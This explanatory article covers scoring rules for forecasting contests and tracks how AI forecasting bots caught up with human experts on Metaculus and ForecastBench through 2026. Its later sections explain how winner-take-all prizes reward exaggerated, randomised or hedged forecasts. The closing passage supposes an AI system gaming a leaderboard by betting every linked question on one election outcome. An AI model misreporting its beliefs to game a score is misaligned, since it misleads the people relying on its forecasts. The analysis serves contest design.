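# Designing Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions to Compare AI and Human Forecasters

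## What makes a forecasting competition incentive-compatible?

In a forecasting competition, the organiser publishes questions about future events, entrants answer with probabilities, and the organiser scores each probability once the outcome is known. The mathematics of these scores goes back to meteorologists in the 1950s, who wanted to compare weather forecasters and keep them honest. Since 2024, such competitions have been a main test of whether AI systems predict as well as skilled people, and the two are now close. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that a team of ten expert human forecasters outscored a team of the ten best AI entrants by 0.26 points per question, a lead too small to distinguish from chance.

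A competition is incentive-compatible if each entrant does best by reporting the probability they believe. Fine comparisons between forecasters are of little use if entrants report probabilities they don't believe. Incentive compatibility depends on the formula that turns a probability into a score, which is the easier part to get right, and on the reward that the organiser attaches to the score.

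### From a question to a score

Metaculus, a forecasting platform that has run contests between people and AI systems since 2024, asked *Will China's youth unemployment rate be greater than 18.0 for August 2024?* (2024). The question opened on 6 September 2024 and closed a day later, before anyone knew the August figure. It specifies a quantity, a threshold and a month, so the answer can only be yes or no.

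The forecasts came from two groups, bots and Pro forecasters (Pros), whom Metaculus selects for their strong records and pays. A bot is a program that fetches an open question, gathers recent news about it, and gives both to a large language model with instructions to end with a probability. Many bots repeat this over several runs or several models and combine the answers. Metaculus instructs the model in its own bots to state the time remaining, the outcome if nothing changes, and a scenario for each answer before giving a probability.

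China's youth unemployment rate had jumped to 17.1% in July. According to Metaculus' *Measuring the forecasting accuracy of AI*, the Pros expected the usual seasonal decline and gave a 6% probability to an August figure above 18.0%, while the bots gave 62%. Forecasters on a companion question, Metaculus' *What will China's youth unemployment rate be for August 2024?* (2024), also expected a fall, with a median guess of 16.5%. The official figure was 18.8%, which Caixin's *China's Urban Youth Unemployment Hits Record for Second Month* (2024) reported as the highest since the series began that January. On 20 September Metaculus resolved the question of whether the rate would exceed 18.0% as Yes, meaning it decided that it had under the question's written criteria.

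The Brier score is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 for yes, 0 for no), averaged over all the questions. Lower scores are better. The Pros' forecast of 6% gives (0.06 − 1)² = 0.88, and the bots' 62% gives (0.62 − 1)² = 0.14.

This result is weak evidence about skill, which scores can show only over many questions. Metaculus picked the question for a list of the most lopsided results, and when 6% is the right forecast, the event still happens about one time in seventeen.

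### The Brier score and the log score

In *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, Brier (1950), a meteorologist at the US Weather Bureau, introduced what is now called the Brier score. He complained that existing schemes tempted forecasters into "playing the system", because it was often easier to work out how a forecast would affect the score than to predict the weather. He wanted a scheme that would "influence the forecaster in no undesirable way". His version added the squared differences between forecast and outcome for both rain and no rain, so it ran from 0 to 2, twice the usual modern scale for yes/no questions. In his example, it rained on three of ten occasions, and the forecasts scored 0.19, better than the 0.42 for forecasting 30% every time.

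The main alternative is the log score, the logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to the outcome that occurred. Higher scores are better, and the maximum is 0, for a forecaster who gave that outcome 100%. On the unemployment question, the bots scored ln 0.62 = −0.48 and the Pros scored ln 0.06 = −2.81.

The log score penalizes confident errors much more heavily than the Brier score does. Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* calculates that a forecaster who moves from 99% to 99.9% on an event gains 0.009 in log score if the event happens and loses 2.3 if it does not. Under the Brier score, the same move adds 0.018 to the penalty if the event does not happen, and the total penalty can never exceed 1. The log score has no lower limit, so a forecaster who gives 0% to something that happens scores minus infinity. Metaculus avoids this by restricting forecasts to between 0.1% and 99.9%.

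Metaculus bases its contest scores on the log score. An entrant's peer score on a question is 100 times the average difference between their log score and those of the other entrants, so the peer scores on each question sum to zero. The head-to-head score is the same comparison between two forecasters or two teams, and Wilson's 0.26 is a head-to-head score.

### Why honesty pays under the Brier score

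A proper scoring rule is a formula that gives forecasters their best expected score when they report their true beliefs. If no other report does equally well, the rule is strictly proper. *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (Waghmare and Ziegel, 2025) lists both the Brier and the log score as strictly proper.

For the Brier score the proof takes a few lines. Let $q$ be the probability that the forecaster believes and $p$ the probability that they report. By their own lights the event happens with probability $q$, which costs them $(1-p)^2$, and fails to happen with probability $1-q$, which costs them $p^2$. The score they expect is therefore

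$$q(1-p)^2 + (1-q)p^2 = p^2 - 2pq + q = (p-q)^2 + q(1-q).$$

The term $q(1-q)$ does not contain $p$, so the forecaster's report cannot change it. The term $(p-q)^2$ is zero when $p = q$ and positive otherwise, so the honest report is the unique best one.

A forecaster who believes an event has a 70% chance of happening gets an expected Brier score of 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21 by reporting 70%, and a worse score of 0.2² + 0.21 = 0.25 by reporting 90%. But reporting 75% worsens the expected score by only 0.0025, so a modest reward for exaggerating could outweigh the penalty.

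Honest reporting also maximizes the expected log score. A forecaster who believes the probability is $q$ and reports $p$ has an expected score of $q \ln p + (1-q)\ln(1-p)$. Its slope in $p$ is $q/p - (1-q)/(1-p)$, which is zero only at $p = q$. Metaculus gives an example using its baseline score, a rescaled log score on which a 50% forecast scores zero. For someone who believes 80%, reporting 80% scores +68 if the event happens and −132 if it doesn't, while reporting 90% scores +85 or −232. The expected score is about 28 points for reporting 80% and about 21 for reporting 90%.

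There are infinitely many proper rules, and one construction produces them. It starts with a strictly convex curve, one that bends upward throughout, which gives the score an honest forecaster expects for each belief from 0 to 1, with higher scores being better. A forecaster who reports probability $p$ is scored using the tangent to the curve at $p$. The score is the tangent's height at 1 if the event happens and its height at 0 if it does not. A forecaster who believes $q$ therefore expects a score equal to the tangent's height at $q$. Because the tangent lies below the curve everywhere except at $p$, this expected score is highest when $p = q$. Gneiting and Raftery (2005) proved in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* that, apart from some irregular cases, every strictly proper rule arises in this way. The curve $-q(1-q)$ yields the Brier score with its sign reversed.

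### A natural rule that fails

Squaring the gap may look like a fussy detail. Why not use the gap itself, and charge a forecaster 0.3 for saying 70% about something that happens? The expected penalty is then

$$q(1-p) + (1-q)p = q + p(1-2q),$$

which is a straight line in $p$. A straight line has its lowest point at one end. For a belief of 70% the penalty is 0.7 − 0.4$p$, so that honesty costs 0.42, reporting 90% costs 0.34, and reporting 100% costs 0.30. Any belief above 50% pushes the report to 1 and any belief below 50% pushes it to 0.

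The same rule also often appears as a reward equal to the probability the forecaster gave to the actual outcome. Neyman's *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) gives the example of a forecaster who believes there is a 70% chance of sun, 20% of cloud and 10% of rain. Reporting those beliefs earns 0.54 on average, while claiming that sun is certain earns 0.70. Gneiting and Raftery show that the rule's counterpart for continuous quantities is also improper, "despite its intuitive appeal".

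An organiser can also undermine a proper scoring rule by the way it combines scores. Metaculus averages each forecaster's score over the time a question is open. It gives the example of a question on whether a new human will land on the Moon before 2030, which can resolve early only as yes. If the average covered only the days up to the landing, a forecaster could gain by answering close to 100% at the start and lowering the forecast later. Metaculus therefore counts the days between an early resolution and the planned closing date as zeros. The skill score common in meteorology divides a forecaster's improvement over a reference forecast by the largest possible improvement. Gneiting and Raftery point out that such ratios are generally improper even when the underlying score is proper, although for the Brier score the gain from misreporting becomes negligible as the number of independent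 forecasts grows.

### Calibration and discrimination

Forecasters with quite different faults can have the same Brier score, because it combines calibration and discrimination into a single number. Calibration is the agreement between stated probabilities and frequencies, so events given a 70% chance should happen about 70% of the time. Discrimination is how well the forecasts separate events that happen from events that do not. A forecaster can be calibrated without discriminating at all. If three days in ten are rainy, someone who forecasts a 30% chance of rain every day is perfectly calibrated, but the forecasts do not distinguish rainy days from dry ones.

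The meteorologist Allan Murphy showed in 1973 how to split the Brier score along these lines, and Nechepurenko and Shuvalov (2026), in *Foresight Arena*, a proposed benchmark for AI forecasters, set out the formula. Group the forecasts by stated probability. If group $k$ has $n_k$ of the $N$ forecasts, a stated probability $p_k$ and an observed frequency $o_k$, and $o$ is the frequency over all questions, then

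$$\text{Brier} = o(1-o) + \frac{1}{N}\sum_k n_k (p_k - o_k)^2 - \frac{1}{N}\sum_k n_k (o_k - o)^2.$$

The term $o(1-o)$ is the uncertainty of the questions, which is the same for everyone who answers them. The next term is calibration error, and the last is discrimination, which improves the score by lowering it. Murphy called these two terms reliability and resolution, respectively. The identity is exact when all the forecasts within each group are equal.

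Suppose eight of twenty questions resolve yes. A forecaster sorts them into ten likely ones, of which seven resolve yes, and ten unlikely ones, of which one does. The uncertainty is 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24. If the forecaster gave 80% to each likely question and 20% to each unlikely one, both groups are off by 0.1, so the calibration error is 0.1² = 0.01. The observed frequencies of 0.7 and 0.1 are each 0.3 from the overall 0.4, so discrimination is 0.3² = 0.09. The Brier score is 0.24 + 0.01 − 0.09 = 0.16. The table compares this forecaster with two who sort the questions identically but assign different probabilities to the groups, and one who does not sort them at all.

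| Answers | Calibration error | Discrimination | Brier score | Average absolute gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% and 10% | 0.00 | 0.09 | 0.15 | 0.30 |
| 80% and 20% | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.32 |
| 100% and 0% | 0.05 | 0.09 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 40% throughout | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.24 | 0.48 |

The forecaster who rounds every forecast to 0% or 100% ranks third under the Brier score but first under the absolute gap, ahead of a perfectly calibrated forecaster with the same knowledge. An improper rule like the absolute gap can therefore rank honest forecasters in the wrong order even when nobody is trying to game it.

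This type of miscalibration is not new. Brier tabulated 85 rain forecasts and found that it rained after only about half of those that gave a probability between 80% and 100%.

### Three formats and two aims

In the simplest format, everyone states probabilities, and the organiser scores them and either publishes the scores or pays according to them. Metaculus runs a leaderboard of this type, giving the major AI models one fixed prompt and updating the ranking as questions resolve. However, Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues (2021) observe in *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* that payment in proportion to a proper score hardly occurs outside experimental laboratories.

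Organisers usually run a tournament with prizes, in which the reward depends on how an entrant's score compares with everyone else's. In Metaculus' spring 2026 tournament, 173 bots forecast on 297 questions, and outside developers competed for $50,000. Ten Pros answered 99 of the same questions, with their forecasts hidden from the bots. Some rewards are not cash. The Good Judgment Project, a geopolitical forecasting tournament, gave its top 2% the title of superforecaster and paid their travel to a conference. Witkowski and colleagues see good reasons for prizes, since one large sum attracts more attention than many small payments and costs less to administer.

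Traders in a prediction market buy and sell contracts that pay a fixed amount if an event happens. Observers read the price as the crowd's probability, so no trader has to state one. Some markets use real money, and others use play money that traders cannot cash in. A trader's profit is a poor substitute for a forecasting score because, as Nechepurenko and Shuvalov note, it also depends on the timing and size of the bets.

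When the entrant is a bot, the incentive affects its developer. A language model has no stake in the prize pool, but the developer decides how to prompt it and whether to push its forecasts towards 0% or 100% before submitting them.

Witkowski and colleagues want a competition to elicit truthful reports and award the prize to the most accurate forecaster. Proper scoring elicits truthful reports when each entrant's reward is their own score and they want the highest average. But when only the top scorer wins, entrants care about their chance of finishing first, and a forecast bolder than their belief can raise that chance. Witkowski and colleagues therefore define incentive compatibility more strictly than propriety. An entrant's true belief must give them a better chance of winning than any other report, whatever they think the others will submit. A competition that awards the prize for the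 best Brier score does not meet this definition.

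## How are AI systems compared with human forecasters, and who is ahead?

Two organisations run ongoing comparisons between AI systems and expert forecasters. Metaculus has tested AI systems against its Pro forecasters in FutureEval, formerly the AI Benchmarking Series, since the third quarter of 2024. The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, which compares AI systems with superforecasters. The experts led both comparisons throughout 2025. By the summer of 2026, the gap in each was too small to distinguish from chance, and AI systems took the first two places in that season's Metaculus Cup, which is open to both people and bots.

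FutureEval and ForecastBench both use live questions, whose outcomes nobody knows yet. According to Epoch AI, a research group that republishes ForecastBench results, this removes the risk that a model saw the answers in training. Several papers had claimed that AI matched superforecasters, but they relied on backtests, in which a system answers questions about past events as if it did not know what happened. Metaculus (2026) reviewed those papers in May and did not accept their claims as conclusive, partly because later information can leak into backtests.

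### How FutureEval works

A FutureEval season lasts three or four months and includes several hundred questions. In spring 2026, Metaculus released one question to the bots every two hours, day and night, and closed it after 90 minutes. Just over half were yes/no questions. Most of the rest asked for a probability distribution over a number, such as how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in the first quarter, and the others were multiple choice. Developers could change their bots during the season, but Metaculus did not change its own.

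Metaculus randomly chose about a third of the questions for the ten Pros, who had three days to answer each one. The Pros could see one another's forecasts and discuss them. The bots answered in the last 90 minutes of those three days, so neither side had much more recent news. Bots and Pros could not see each other's forecasts, so a bot could not copy a Pro. Metaculus scored the forecasts that stood when the question closed.

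The main result compares a team of bots with a team of Pros. To pick the bot team, Metaculus ranks all the bots on the questions that the Pros did not answer and takes the top ten. Choosing bots by their scores on the questions both teams answered would partly select for luck on those questions and make the bot team look better than it is. A team's forecast is the median of its members' probabilities on a yes/no question and the average of their distributions on a numeric question.

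Written out, the head-to-head score for a question is

$$100 \ln\left(\frac{p_{\text{bots}}}{p_{\text{Pros}}}\right),$$

where each $p$ is the probability that the team gave to what actually happened. Negative scores mean that the Pros did better. The Chinese unemployment question, with the bots at 62% and the Pros at 6%, gives +234. One result like that moves the average over a hundred questions by more than two points.

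These units are hard to interpret, so Metaculus gives an example. Suppose an event has exactly a 50% chance. One forecaster always says 50%, and another says 30% or 70% at random, so the second is always 20 percentage points off. The second forecaster's head-to-head score against the first will average about −9. By the same arithmetic, a forecaster who is 29 percentage points off would average −20, and one who is under 4 points off would average −0.26.

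### Six seasons of Pros against bots

Metaculus has published comparisons of bots and Pro forecasters for six seasons. These don't include fall 2025, though it also held a bot tournament that season.

| Season | Bot team's head-to-head score | 95% confidence interval | Pros who beat every bot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 | – |
| Q4 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 | – |
| Q1 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 | 10 of 10 |
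| Q2 2025 | −20.03 | −28.63 to −11.41 | 10 of 10 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.87 to 2.37 | 9 of 10 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | about −7 to 6 (calculated from p = 0.935) | 4 of 10 |

For the two 2024 seasons, Metaculus compared individual bots with the median of the Pros' forecasts instead of with each Pro. The median beat all 34 bots that had answered more than half of the questions in the third quarter, and all 32 that had done so in the fourth.

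In the third quarter of 2024, Metaculus found that the early bots overestimated how likely events were. When the bot team gave an event a 29% chance, it happened 12% of the time. The bots' forecasts were also inconsistent. For example, the chance that the total value of all cryptocurrencies exceeds $1.5 trillion must equal the chance that it exceeds $2 trillion plus the chance that it ends up in between. On average, the bot team's forecasts for the two parts added up to 24% more than its forecast for the whole, while the Pros' added up to 2% more.

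By the fourth quarter, the best bot was about as well calibrated as the Pros, but the Pros had better discrimination. Their average forecast was 44 percentage points higher on questions that resolved yes than on those that resolved no, compared with 26 points for the bot. The bot team had only one bot that season because Metaculus at the time chose whichever team size had scored best on the other questions. Metaculus adopted the fixed team of ten in the first quarter of 2025.

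Poor research was part of the bot's problem. It gave Nvidia a 3% chance of being the world's most valuable company at the end of 2024, apparently working from a market value of $1.2 trillion when the true figure was about $3.6 trillion. The Pros had the right figure and gave Nvidia a 72% chance. Nvidia did not finish the year in first place, so the bot gained 124 points even though its forecast was badly flawed.

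The gap then widened in 2025, even though language models were improving quickly. One likely reason is that Metaculus, which had previously asked only yes/no questions, added numeric and multiple-choice ones. Wilson and Bash report that in the first quarter the bot team scored −37.5 on multiple-choice questions and −9.8 on yes/no questions. The Pros were probably getting better too. They had practised as a team, and those Metaculus asked said this had helped them more than AI tools had.

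Metaculus' own bot running GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, came 4th of 55 bots in the first season and 82nd of 96 in the fourth. Its prompt and news source changed slightly over that time, so it is an imperfect control, but the steep fall suggests that the other bots had become much stronger. Over the four seasons, the confidence intervals were too wide for Metaculus to tell whether the gap between the bots and the Pros was narrowing or widening.

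In spring 2026, the bot team's score rose from −20.03 to −1.25, and the two confidence intervals do not overlap. *Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone* (Wilson, 2026) describes a narrow win for the Pros that was not statistically significant. The Pros outscored the bots on 64% of the questions, but many of the bots' wins were by larger margins. The bots did better than the Pros on numeric questions (3.47) and worse on yes/no (−2.51) and multiple-choice questions (−5.02), though the samples are small and the differences could easily be noise.

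Better models explain some of the rise. Among outside developers who answered Metaculus' survey, the ten with the highest scores all used GPT-5.2 or a later OpenAI model. The software around the model also began to matter more. Metaculus' own bots make a simple search and run one short prompt five times. The best of them came second of 96 in the second quarter of 2025, but 18th of 173 in spring 2026. Testing a model with a plain prompt therefore underestimates what a good developer can do with it. On Metaculus' leaderboard of models run with a fixed prompt, the best was still about 16 peer-score points behind the Pros in May 2026. A straight-line projection showed such bots passing the Pros around June 2027.

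The two teams were even closer in the summer season, but the change from −1.25 to −0.26 is well within the noise (p = 0.784). Wilson also scored a team of all 274 bots, which got −12.08. The result therefore applies only to the best ten bots that a qualifying round can find, and a typical bot is still a good deal worse than the Pros.

The count of Pros who beat every bot fell from nine in the spring to four in the summer. This looks like a more dramatic change than the team scores show, but it is also a more fragile number. Metaculus ranks individuals by the sum of their scores, to reward answering more questions, so a bot that misses some of them drops down the list. In the spring table that Metaculus published, a bot called Preseen-Chestnut averaged 23.16 points, which was better than six of the ten Pros, but it answered only 71 of the 99 questions and finished 15th. Ranked by average,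 only four Pros would have beaten every bot that season as well. (With 71 questions, of course, its average is also less certain.)

### How ForecastBench works

ForecastBench covers more questions than FutureEval and needs less human labour. All of its questions are yes/no. About half are dataset questions, which software generates from templates and data series such as economic statistics, share prices, armed conflict records and Wikipedia figures. The other half are market questions, taken from the prediction markets Manifold and Polymarket and the forecasting platforms run by Metaculus and RAND.

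Dataset questions and market questions test rather different skills. For a dataset question, a forecaster mostly has to look up the history of a series and work out how often it moves by a given amount, which language models can do for hundreds of series. Market questions more often concern one-off events with no long record to consult. The Forecasting Research Institute considers market questions in some ways the better test of human-like forecasting skill.

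In October 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute opened the benchmark to submissions from outside developers. Its tournament leaderboard allows any method, including web search, extra training and combining several models. A separate baseline leaderboard covers models given simple prompts and no news. A new entry appears on the tournament leaderboard 50 days after submission. Meanwhile, a preliminary leaderboard ranks systems on dataset questions alone, leaving out market questions, once at least 225 dataset questions have resolved, typically after about ten days. The Institute's checks suggest that these early rankings are fairly stable.

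ForecastBench's superforecaster answers date from July 2024. The Institute has not repeated the exercise since, so today's AI systems have answered different questions from the superforecasters, and the Institute relies on a difficulty adjustment to compare them. FutureEval avoids this problem by having Pros and bots answer the same questions within the same few days, but its sample is much smaller.

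### From a clear human lead to parity

When ForecastBench began, superforecasters ranked first and the median member of the public second, ahead of every model. By October 2025 the public median had fallen to 22nd, but superforecasters still led with a difficulty-adjusted Brier score of 0.081, compared with 0.101 for the best model, OpenAI's GPT-4.5 (lower is better). The Forecasting Research Institute, which runs the benchmark, estimated that the leading models were improving by 0.016 a year. A linear extrapolation projected that they would match superforecasters in November 2026, with a 95% interval from December 2025 to January 2028.

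Superforecasters kept their lead into 2026. In March of that year, the Institute moved to the Brier Index, a rescaled Brier score on which answering 50% to every question earns 50 and perfect foresight earns 100. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* reported that superforecasters led by 80.3 to 75.8 on market questions. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' forecasts, so it has a commercial interest in the result, but the scores came from the Institute's leaderboard.

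AI systems caught up on dataset questions in May, and the overall gap closed in July. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several entries were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters. The top entry, from the company Cassi AI, breaks each question into smaller ones, searches for recent information and filters it, collects forecasts from several models, and has another model weigh the reasoning and give a final probability. The p-value for its comparison with the superforecasters was 0.41, compared with 0.16 and 0.15 for two entries from xAI and 0.14 for one from Google DeepMind.

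Cassi's system also ranked above the superforecasters' median on market questions, the first named entrant to do so. On the preliminary leaderboard, which has only dataset questions, 17 entries were ahead of the superforecasters, up from one shortly before.

The Institute cautioned that its comparison extrapolates from forecasts made in 2024, which becomes less reliable as time passes, and that the rankings could shift as more questions resolve. The confidence intervals overlap a great deal, so the results fit parity better than an AI lead. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objected that nobody had checked whether the top systems were forecasting independently or mostly repeating the market prices they were shown.

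The spring 2026 FutureEval results are another reason to be careful about generalising from ForecastBench. A bot called cassi, presumably from the same company, came sixth among the bots and finished behind all ten Pros in the ranking of individuals on the shared questions. The question mix was different and the software may have been too, but a system can evidently match superforecasters in one comparison and trail the experts in another within a few months.

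The best way to fix the ageing human baseline is to collect a new one. The Institute promised new superforecaster forecasts for fall 2026, but no results appear to have been published as of early December.

### The Metaculus Cup

In the Metaculus Cup, people and bots enter as individuals and compete on the same leaderboard. Each season has roughly fifty questions on things like elections and wars. Forecasters can update their answers while a question is open, and Metaculus ranks them by their total peer score over that whole period.

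The best of Metaculus' own simple bots came 33rd of 1,130 in the spring 2026 Cup. Many entrants answer only a few questions, which limits their total score, and the bot was below the middle of the 54 entrants who had answered more than three quarters of the questions. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* reported that a stronger system, from the start-up Preseen, came third that season, behind two humans.

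AI systems finished first and second in the summer 2026 Cup. No AI had won the Cup before, the news agency AFP reported in October. On 20 August, while the Cup was still running, *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) listed a bot called laertes in first place, humans in second and third, and bots in fourth and fifth. De Neufville, a forecaster who works with Preseen, had written a year earlier that the best language models could not compete with the best human forecasters on social and political questions, but now thought they were close.

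Differences between the contests could account for the different result in FutureEval, where four Pros beat every bot that same summer. FutureEval takes a single snapshot of each forecast at closing time, whereas the Cup rewards keeping forecasts up to date for weeks, which takes a bot very little effort and a person a good deal of attention. The Cup's human entrants are also whoever signs up, while the Pros are a selected team who can read one another's reasoning.

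With fifty questions and hundreds of entrants, the winner, whether human or bot, has almost certainly been lucky as well as good. The Cup result is therefore decent evidence that the best bots rank with the top human forecasters, but poor evidence that they are better.

### What "statistically indistinguishable" means

In the results above, the phrase means that a test failed to rule out equal accuracy, not that it found equal accuracy.

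In early 2025, Metaculus published its results for the fourth quarter of 2024 under a title announcing that bots were closing the gap. The bot team had scored −8.9 against the Pros, which was not significantly different from zero (p = 0.079). One reader who skimmed the results concluded that bots were almost as good as Pros, then realised that a study with a single question would also have found no significant difference. Metaculus conceded that the title was "a bit dramatic". The bots lost by twice as much in the next two seasons.

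A p-value is the probability that luck alone would produce a gap at least as large as the one observed if the two sides were equally accurate. For summer 2026 it was 93.5%, so the gap of 0.26 gives no reason to think that the Pros are better. But this does not mean there is a 93.5% chance that the teams are equally good, since a small sample of very noisy questions could give the same p-value even if one side had a substantial advantage.

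The p-values from different contests are not all directly comparable, because some are one-sided and others two-sided. The summer figure is two-sided, so it counts large gaps in either direction. The spring figure, 0.247, is one-sided and counts only gaps in the Pros' favour; the two-sided equivalent is about 0.49. ForecastBench's p-values are also one-sided. The 0.14 for Google DeepMind's entry means that, if it were really as accurate as the superforecasters, luck would produce a gap at least this large in the same direction about one time in seven. That makes the two "indistinguishable" by the usual 5% standard, but parity is much more doubtful here than for Cassi, whose p-value is 0.41.

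The confidence interval is more informative because it shows which gaps the data can rule out. The spring interval, −4.87 to 2.37, excludes anything like the 20-point deficit of a year earlier, so the bots' improvement relative to the Pros is real. It is consistent with a small lead for the bots, but also with a Pro lead of nearly 5 points, which in the coin-flip example corresponds to being about 15 percentage points off.

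To support a claim that the two sides are equal, an organiser would have to decide beforehand the largest gap that would be too small to matter, then show that the whole confidence interval fits within that margin. With a margin of 5 points in either direction, the spring result would just pass. The summer result is weaker evidence for a tie and would fail, even though its gap is smaller, because a gap of 0.26 with a p-value of 0.935 implies an interval of roughly −7 to 6, nearly twice as wide as the spring one.

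## Why can a prize for the best score reward dishonest forecasts?

The Brier and log scores reward honesty on average, but in a contest with a single prize, an entrant who finishes second gets no more than one who finishes last. So an entrant's best report is the one most likely to win, which is often not the probability they believe.

### One question, two entrants

Suppose an entrant and a rival forecast a single yes/no question, whoever has the lower Brier score wins the prize, and a coin toss settles ties. Both believe the event has a 60% chance, and the rival reports 60%. If the entrant also reports 60%, they tie, and the entrant wins half the time. If the entrant reports 61% instead, they score 0.1521 against the rival's 0.16 when the event happens, and 0.3721 against 0.36 when it does not. The entrant therefore wins whenever the event happens. Exaggerating raises their chance of winning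 from 50% to 60% and worsens their expected Brier score by only 0.01² = 0.0001.

The rival can work this out too, and report 62%. Each has a reason to go higher than the other until both report 100%. Neither then gains by reporting less, because a lower report wins only if the event doesn't happen, which has a 40% chance. Each entrant has the same 50% chance of winning as if both had been honest, but the organiser has two forecasts of certainty for an event that both entrants think is 60% likely. Those forecasts have an expected Brier score of 0.40, compared with 0.24 for honest ones.

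This can happen even when the entrants disagree. Witkowski and colleagues give the example of two forecasters who believe an event has an 80% and a 90% chance of happening, respectively. If both report honestly, the first wins only if the event does not happen, which they think has a 20% chance. If the first instead reports anything above 90%, they win whenever the event happens, which they think has an 80% chance.

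Many forecasters care about both their score and beating other people. Lichtendahl and Winkler (2007), in *Probability Elicitation, Scoring Rules, and Competition Among Forecasters*, modelled these two motives for two forecasters paid by a proper score. They found that a forecaster who wants to do better than the other should typically report a probability closer to 0% or 100% than they believe.

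### More entrants and more questions

Suppose ten rivals all honestly report 60%. An entrant who agrees and also reports 60% has a one in eleven chance of winning, about 9%. Reporting 61% raises the chance of winning to 60%, and reporting 59% raises it to 40%. Both beat the honest report because they separate the entrant from the crowd. Sempere's *Incentive Problems With Current Forecasting Competitions* describes a contest that paid only the winner and asked by what margin Joe Biden would win or lose Georgia. A close race was perhaps the most likely result, but because most forecasts were clustered around it, forecasting a lopsided margin could have given an entrant a better chance of first place.

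Weak entrants gain most from extreme reports. *Hedging and Approximate Truthfulness in Traditional Forecasting Competitions* (Monroe, Thilagar and colleagues, 2024) analyses a contest in which one forecaster knows whether an event has a 30% or a 70% chance. The other knows only that these are equally likely, so their honest forecast is 50%. If the uninformed forecaster reports 50%, they win only when the less likely outcome occurs, which is 30% of the time. If they instead choose 0% or 100% at random, they win 40% of the time, even against an informed forecaster who rounds to 0% or 100%.

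A contest with many questions can still reward gambling, because a large field gives luck many more chances. Aldous (2019), in *A Prediction Tournament Paradox*, works through a contest with 100 questions that are all exact coin flips. Someone who reports 50% every time has a total squared error of exactly 25. Someone who picks 40% or 60% at random each time averages 26, but has around a 15% chance of beating the perfect forecaster. In a field of 300 where everyone else says 50%, an honest forecaster wins one time in 300, while one who adds random errors wins about one time in seven.

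Forecasters who are far ahead have the opposite incentive. Monroe and colleagues show that they can gain by hedging, or moving their forecasts towards everyone else's to protect their lead. Suppose a leader knows that each of 32 questions has a 90% favourite, while the rivals say 50% throughout. If the leader reports 90%, they lose the contest when ten or more favourites fail. If they report 70%, they lose only when thirteen or more fail. Monroe and colleagues prove that this incentive persists however many questions the organiser adds, contrary to the common belief that long contests make everyone honest. Hedging helps very little in this example, though, because ten or more failures would occur only about once in 1,200 contests, so an honest leader would almost certainly win anyway.

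The incentive to misreport nearly vanishes when two entrants are closely matched and each is unsure what the other will forecast. The chance of winning then rises almost linearly with the score, so a forecaster who maximizes one nearly maximizes the other. Monroe and colleagues prove this only for two entrants. They expect the result to weaken quickly with more entrants, because each must then beat the best of all the others and is in effect always behind. Adding questions can also bring the incentive back, because over a long contest a small difference in skill becomes a lead that the weaker entrant has no realistic chance of closing by forecasting honestly.

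### The best forecaster may lose to honest rivals

Luck alone can also keep the best forecaster from winning. Aldous simulated contests with 100 questions and 300 entrants, none of whom behaved strategically. Each entrant's forecasts were off from the true probability by a fixed amount, up or down at random, and that amount ranged evenly from 0 to 30 percentage points across entrants.

In a contest between two people, an entrant who missed by 10 points beat one who missed by 15 about three times in four. But in the full field of 300, the winner was most often around the 100th most accurate, and the very best forecasters never won. The most accurate entrants gave almost identical forecasts and got almost identical scores, as if they were a single entrant. Entrants who missed by about 10 points scored worse on average, but there were many of them and their errors differed, so some were bound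 to have erred mostly in the direction of what happened.

When Aldous made even the best entrants miss by at least 5 points, skill began to matter again, and when misses started at 15 points, better forecasters were more likely to win. The winners were still less concentrated among the very best than one might guess. He also notes that his model assumes independent errors, whereas real forecasters read the same news and tend to be wrong in the same direction. The finding that the best never win is therefore an extreme case, but winning a single tournament is still only modest evidence of skill.

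### Winners who planned it

Andrew Landgraf, a statistician, won the 2017 contest to forecast the American college basketball tournament on Kaggle, which runs data science competitions. He beat more than 440 competitors, according to *The Statistician Way to Win Your College Hoops Bracket*, published by his employer, Battelle. Competitors had to forecast the probability of each team beating every other, and each could submit two sets of forecasts.

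Landgraf built one model of the games and another of what his rivals would submit. He simulated the tournament and the competition 10,000 times and looked for "the submission with the highest chance of finishing with a prize" (quoted by Witkowski and colleagues). Prizes went to the top five. In an interview extract in the blog post *wisdom of week 20* (2017), he estimated that he had a 15% chance of a top-five place with his honest probabilities and a 25% chance with two optimized entries. Part of that gain came from the second entry, so the figures do not isolate the effect of misreporting.

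*Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) quotes the winner of another contest, in 2022, who also spoke openly about structuring the answers "to maximize my probability of winning". This forecaster estimated the chance of winning as the probability of being accurate divided by the number of competitors with similar predictions, which is the same reasoning as in the case of the ten rivals at 60%.

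### Betting on one version of the future

The examples so far treat each question as a separate gamble. Paleka and colleagues describe a more powerful strategy that uses the links between questions. In their example, an AI system in September 2024 has to forecast events in 2025, such as whether the US government will resume collecting student loan payments. Many of the answers depend on who wins the presidential election in November.

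Suppose the chance that collection resumes is 90% if the Republican wins and 30% if the Democrat wins, and each candidate is equally likely to win. The honest forecast is 60%. To try to top the ranking, a system can instead assume the Republican will win, forecast 90%, and answer every related question on the same assumption. If the Republican does win, its expected Brier score is 0.09, against 0.18 for the honest forecast. If the Democrat wins, it is 0.57 against 0.30. The Brier score favors the honest forecast on average, at 0.24 against 0.33 for the gamble. But the contest takes place only once, and the gamble gives the system a 50% chance of being well ahead on all the related questions at once.

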